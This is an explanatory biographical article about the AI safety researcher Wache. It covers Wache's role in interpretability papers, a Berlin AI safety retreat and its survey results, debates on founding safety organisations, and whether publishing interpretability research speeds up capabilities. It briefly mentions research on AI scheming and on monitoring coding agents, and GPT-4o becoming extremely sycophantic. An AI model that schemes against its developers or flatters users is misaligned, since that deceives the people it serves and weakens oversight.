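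By then this research had moved from Apollo Research to Goodfire, an interpretability company. Bushnaq and Braun were at Goodfire by June 2025, though they had done most of the work on the second method at Apollo Research. According to the AXRP episode *41 - Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (Filan, 2025), Lee Sharkey, a co-founder of Apollo Research, had also recently left for Goodfire. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes work on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend, and on monitoring coding agents.

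### Wache's part in the project

The contribution statement in Bushnaq and colleagues' LIB paper covers theory, infrastructure, analysis, writing and leadership, and it lists a role for every author except Wache.

The entries for the other two independent authors, Avery Griffin and Jörn Stöhler, describe work on early versions of the code and analysis. Wache may also have worked on an early version, but no known source confirms it. Wache's listing as an author suggests a contribution but doesn't show whether it was theory, code, experiments or writing.

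Other accounts of the project do not settle the question. Wache is not an author of the companion theory paper and is not thanked in it. The summary post and Bushnaq and colleagues' notice on Apollo Research's website both name Wache as an outside collaborator, but they cover the two papers together. The five collaborators they name are exactly the two papers' outside authors, so the list adds nothing about what each person did. Wache is not an author of any of the three papers on decomposing weights.

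## Views on building the AI safety field

Wache has also done field building, the work of bringing people into AI safety and helping them work together. Wache gave their views on it in an event report, a talk and some forum posts and comments, nearly all from 2023.

### The retreat in Berlin

Wache organised the AI Safety Europe Retreat with Carolin Basilowski, using money from the Long-Term Future Fund. The retreat brought 67 people together for three days to learn, meet each other and make progress on their work. About half were students, and everyone either worked on AI safety or intended to. *AI Safety Europe Retreat 2023 Retrospective* (Wache, 2023) describes AI safety researchers in continental Europe as scattered, unlike those around San Francisco. Wache already knew many of them, but the retreat made them feel like a community.

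The retreat was an "unconference". Participants prepared talks, discussions and workshops in advance, then added them to an empty timetable, with several sessions running at once. Most sessions had 10 to 20 people. Wache likes this format partly because it discourages deference. If an event presents some people as speakers, the others tend to trust their opinions and keep quiet when something seems wrong or confusing. It is easier to disagree when anyone can run a session.

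The organisers encouraged participants to notice when they were confused and to ask basic questions. They also asked them to think regularly about how to solve the whole problem, to keep the big picture in mind. Each morning, participants filled in a sheet with their priority for the day and the confusions they most wanted to resolve. They were free to leave any session or conversation that wasn't a good use of their time.

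One reader of the report worried about quality control. An AI safety researcher had told this reader that poor new research was adding noise to the field, and a persuasive but weak session could draw people away from better work. Wache replied that a high bar for sessions can be harmful. One of the sessions Wache learned most from had no expert or polished presentation, but its leader knew more than Wache did, and the group was small enough for plenty of questions.

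Wache also pointed to the norm of leaving unhelpful sessions, which participants had praised in their feedback. The reader had seen students stay despite similar encouragement to leave, because walking out goes against social convention. The norm also does little to address the reader's original worry, since people are unlikely to walk out of a session that has persuaded them.

A commenter also asked why established researchers would travel to Germany to meet junior people, whose ideas might be obvious or bad. Wache answered that most new contacts make little difference but a few make a large one. Someone who already knows 200 people in the field can still benefit from meeting ten more if one of them turns out to be a good collaborator. Events also make it easier to start a conversation, whereas a call with a stranger seems to need a reason. Wache had not found anyone at the retreat too junior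 to be interesting.

Wache wanted more senior people at a future retreat and planned to approach AI safety institutions to find them. They also wanted a larger event because they had closed applications early and missed perhaps 50 more qualified applicants.

### What the two surveys found

A feedback form at the end of the retreat asked participants how many more people in AI safety they would now feel comfortable asking for a small professional favour, such as half an hour's feedback on a draft. The average was 6.7. This is a stricter measure than the number of people each participant met, but it doesn't show what participants did after the retreat.

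Wache therefore ran a second survey four months later, and 36 people (about 54% of participants) replied. The last column of the table shows what the shares would be if nobody who didn't reply had benefited in that way.

| Reported effect | People | Share of replies | Share of all 67 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made useful connections | 26 | 72% | 39% |
| Got a better picture of the field | 13 | 36% | 19% |
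| Started a research collaboration | 7 | 19% | 10% |
| Reconsidered which area to work in | 7 | 19% | 10% |
| Applied to SERI MATS | 5 | 14% | 7% |

Four people from the retreat got into the online training stage of SERI MATS, and two got into the in-person research programme. One participant left a job to move into AI safety. On the last day, nine people said they would start a project because of the retreat. Wache expected about five to follow through and was surprised to find that more than nine people had started one.

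The survey is reasonable evidence that the retreat put people in touch with each other, since even the lowest estimate for useful connections is 39%. It is weaker evidence about careers. Wache, one of the organisers, sorted the free-text answers into categories and calls those categories "pretty subjective". People who gained little may also have been less likely to reply. Wache left out anything respondents said they would have done anyway, but had no comparison group to check those judgements. Many respondents were already trying to enter the field, so some would probably have applied to SERI MATS without the retreat.

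Wache suspects that the survey also missed some benefits. Concrete results are easier to remember than vaguer ones, such as a sense of community, which Wache thinks may matter more.

### New organisations or larger ones

People introduced to the field at a retreat still need somewhere to work. In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Hobbhahn (2023) argued that there were far too few places to do so. From hiring rounds and the rejections he had seen, he guessed that the field had 2 to 20 times as many capable people as openings, depending on how much training they would need first. He thought independent research was a poor substitute because few people with families or established careers would take the risk. He expected little loss even if more than half of the new organisations failed, since many of their staff would otherwise not have worked on AI safety.

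Wache agreed, but had previously thought it better to expand existing organisations, which already have managers and operations staff and allow more people to collaborate. Those organisations were not simply hiring more people, however, and after talking to a few people who worked there, Wache concluded that growth is harder than it looks. Large organisations are harder to manage and slower to change direction. Their projects also share a reputation, so a failure by one team can damage the others.

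As further evidence, Wache noted that companies often press employees to work long hours when they could hire more people part-time. This fits the idea that coordination takes a lot of time and effort, but training costs and per-employee benefits could also explain it.

In the same discussion, Wache said they would love to see an AI safety version of Charity Entrepreneurship's incubation programme, which helps people found new charities. Catalyze Impact later set out to do something similar for AI safety research organisations.

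Ajeya Cotra, who funded technical AI safety work at Open Philanthropy, was more cautious. She wrote that grants to new organisations, especially those with younger and less experienced founders, often bring complications that other grants do not. She therefore set a higher bar for helping someone start an organisation than for funding the same person's training. She was the only person there working mainly on technical grants. An incubator could train and vet founders, but someone would still need time to assess their proposals.

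Another commenter thought that more independent organisations would create more points of failure, including leaks of dangerous information and accidental progress on AI capabilities. They preferred small groups under the full control of larger ones. Wache's point about reputation favours separate organisations, but separating them does not stop leaked information from spreading. *AI safety undervalues founders*, a later forum post, identifies a different obstacle: research jobs often bring more status and pay than founding an organisation.

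### Slides and study cards

Wache's talk at EAGxBerlin was also a form of field building. Wache wanted both to survey the research and to give people a structure for thinking about it. Half of the planned 50 minutes went to concrete examples of research. The talk presents alignment as one category alongside related activities such as evaluations, threat modelling (working out how AI could cause harm) and governance. It also covers disagreements within the field. Wache edited the slides and added explanations before posting them.

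The study cards cover a much narrower subject, the QACI ("question-answer counterfactual interval") proposal that Wache had been evaluating. It defines an AI system's goal using the answers a person would have given if asked different questions. Leake and Persson set out the mathematics from the bottom up in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, written at Orthogonal, an agent foundations organisation. They direct newcomers to a separate narrative explanation.

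Wache made the cards for Anki, a program that tests users on each card at increasing intervals. The proposal clearly needed more explanation. One reader complained that Leake and Persson's post had a lot of mathematics but little about its purpose, and asked why the proposal used cryptographic signatures and what QACI stood for. Cards can help someone remember definitions and see how they fit together, but cannot show whether the proposal would work.

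These materials show some of Wache's working habits, although Wache has not published a guide to theoretical research. The cards, like the illustrated post on causality, break a difficult theory into small pieces that readers can test themselves on. The retreat's morning sheet applied a similar approach to research, with a prompt for people to name what confused them.

### The risks of publishing interpretability research

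Wache was less sure whether researchers should share everything they learn. Interpretability research could make AI safer, but understanding networks better could also help developers build more powerful ones. In *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a LessWrong post from September 2023, Wache presented what they saw as a real example of this worry, which had been mostly theoretical.

The example was H3 ("Hungry Hungry Hippos"), a language-model architecture from December 2022. Most language models use attention, which compares each token (a word or part of a word) with the others in a text, so computation grows in proportion to n² for a text of n tokens. H3 mostly replaces attention with a state space model, which keeps a running summary of the text, and its computation grows in proportion to n log n. If a text grows from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, attention needs 100 times as much computation,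 while H3's method needs about 13 times as much.

H3's designers drew on Anthropic's research into induction heads, the parts of a transformer that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Ada Lovelace" has appeared once and "Ada" appears again, an induction head makes "Lovelace" a more likely next word. The designers used this work to sketch how a small attention model could solve associative recall, a test in which a model reads pairs such as "a 2, c 4, b 3" and must answer "2" when "a" appears again. Earlier state space models were bad at this, and the designers built H3 to fix that. Hyena's designers, who built on H3, also credited interpretability research.

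Wache thought the two architectures would probably not bring advanced AI much closer and were unlikely to become the state of the art, but took the risks of publishing more seriously because of the example. They called the effect on capabilities a strong argument for keeping most good interpretability research private, and suggested learning from how military researchers share results with each other. But they also thought interpretability was probably crucial for alignment and that secrecy would slow it considerably, and concluded, "it's not clear to me if it is worth it".

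Commenters disagreed about how much H3 showed. One knew of earlier advances credited to interpretability, but none that had improved the leading models. This commenter cited the "Bitter Lesson", the observation that simple methods with more computing power tend to beat specially designed ones, but admitted that one lasting exception could have a very large effect.

Another commenter thought interpretability was harmful on balance because capabilities are easier to improve than alignment and more people work on them. This commenter wanted researchers to study narrower questions, especially what values a model has. Someone replied that one more way to improve capabilities may add little if many already exist, whereas a single workable approach to alignment could be extremely valuable. This is a good objection to the general argument, but it does not show which effect is larger in practice.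 Another commenter thought barriers to publishing would do more damage than the leaks by preventing a healthy academic field from forming.

Hobbhahn took a middle position in *There should be more AI safety orgs*. He accepted that new findings in interpretability could help capabilities, and recommended that organisations consult trusted outsiders and limit how widely they share risky results. Wache took part in public interpretability research despite their doubts, and their paper with Apollo Research appeared eight months after the case study.

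Later evidence makes the worry more credible. Mamba, a newer state space model, matched strong transformers in training efficiency and needed much less compute to run, and its designers also cited the work on induction heads. Its fixed-size memory limits how much text it can copy exactly, but other designers have combined similar layers with attention. Wache's prediction that this type of architecture would not reach the state of the art looks weaker than it did in 2023. How much interpretability contributed is still unclear, since researchers were already using simple tasks to find weaknesses in their models.

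Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, makes the stronger claim that the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, including H3. He also rejects the argument from the Bitter Lesson. He notes that researchers who studied how transformers represent word order found better ways to encode it, and that these helped make today's very long context windows possible. Potts wants to show that interpretability is useful, so he has a reason to credit it generously, and he defines the field broadly.

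Potts was much less positive about interpretability's contribution to safety, writing in August 2025 that he still had no success story in which it had made AI safer. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, for example, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. If Potts is right on both points, interpretability had by then done more for capabilities than for safety, which is the outcome Wache worried about.
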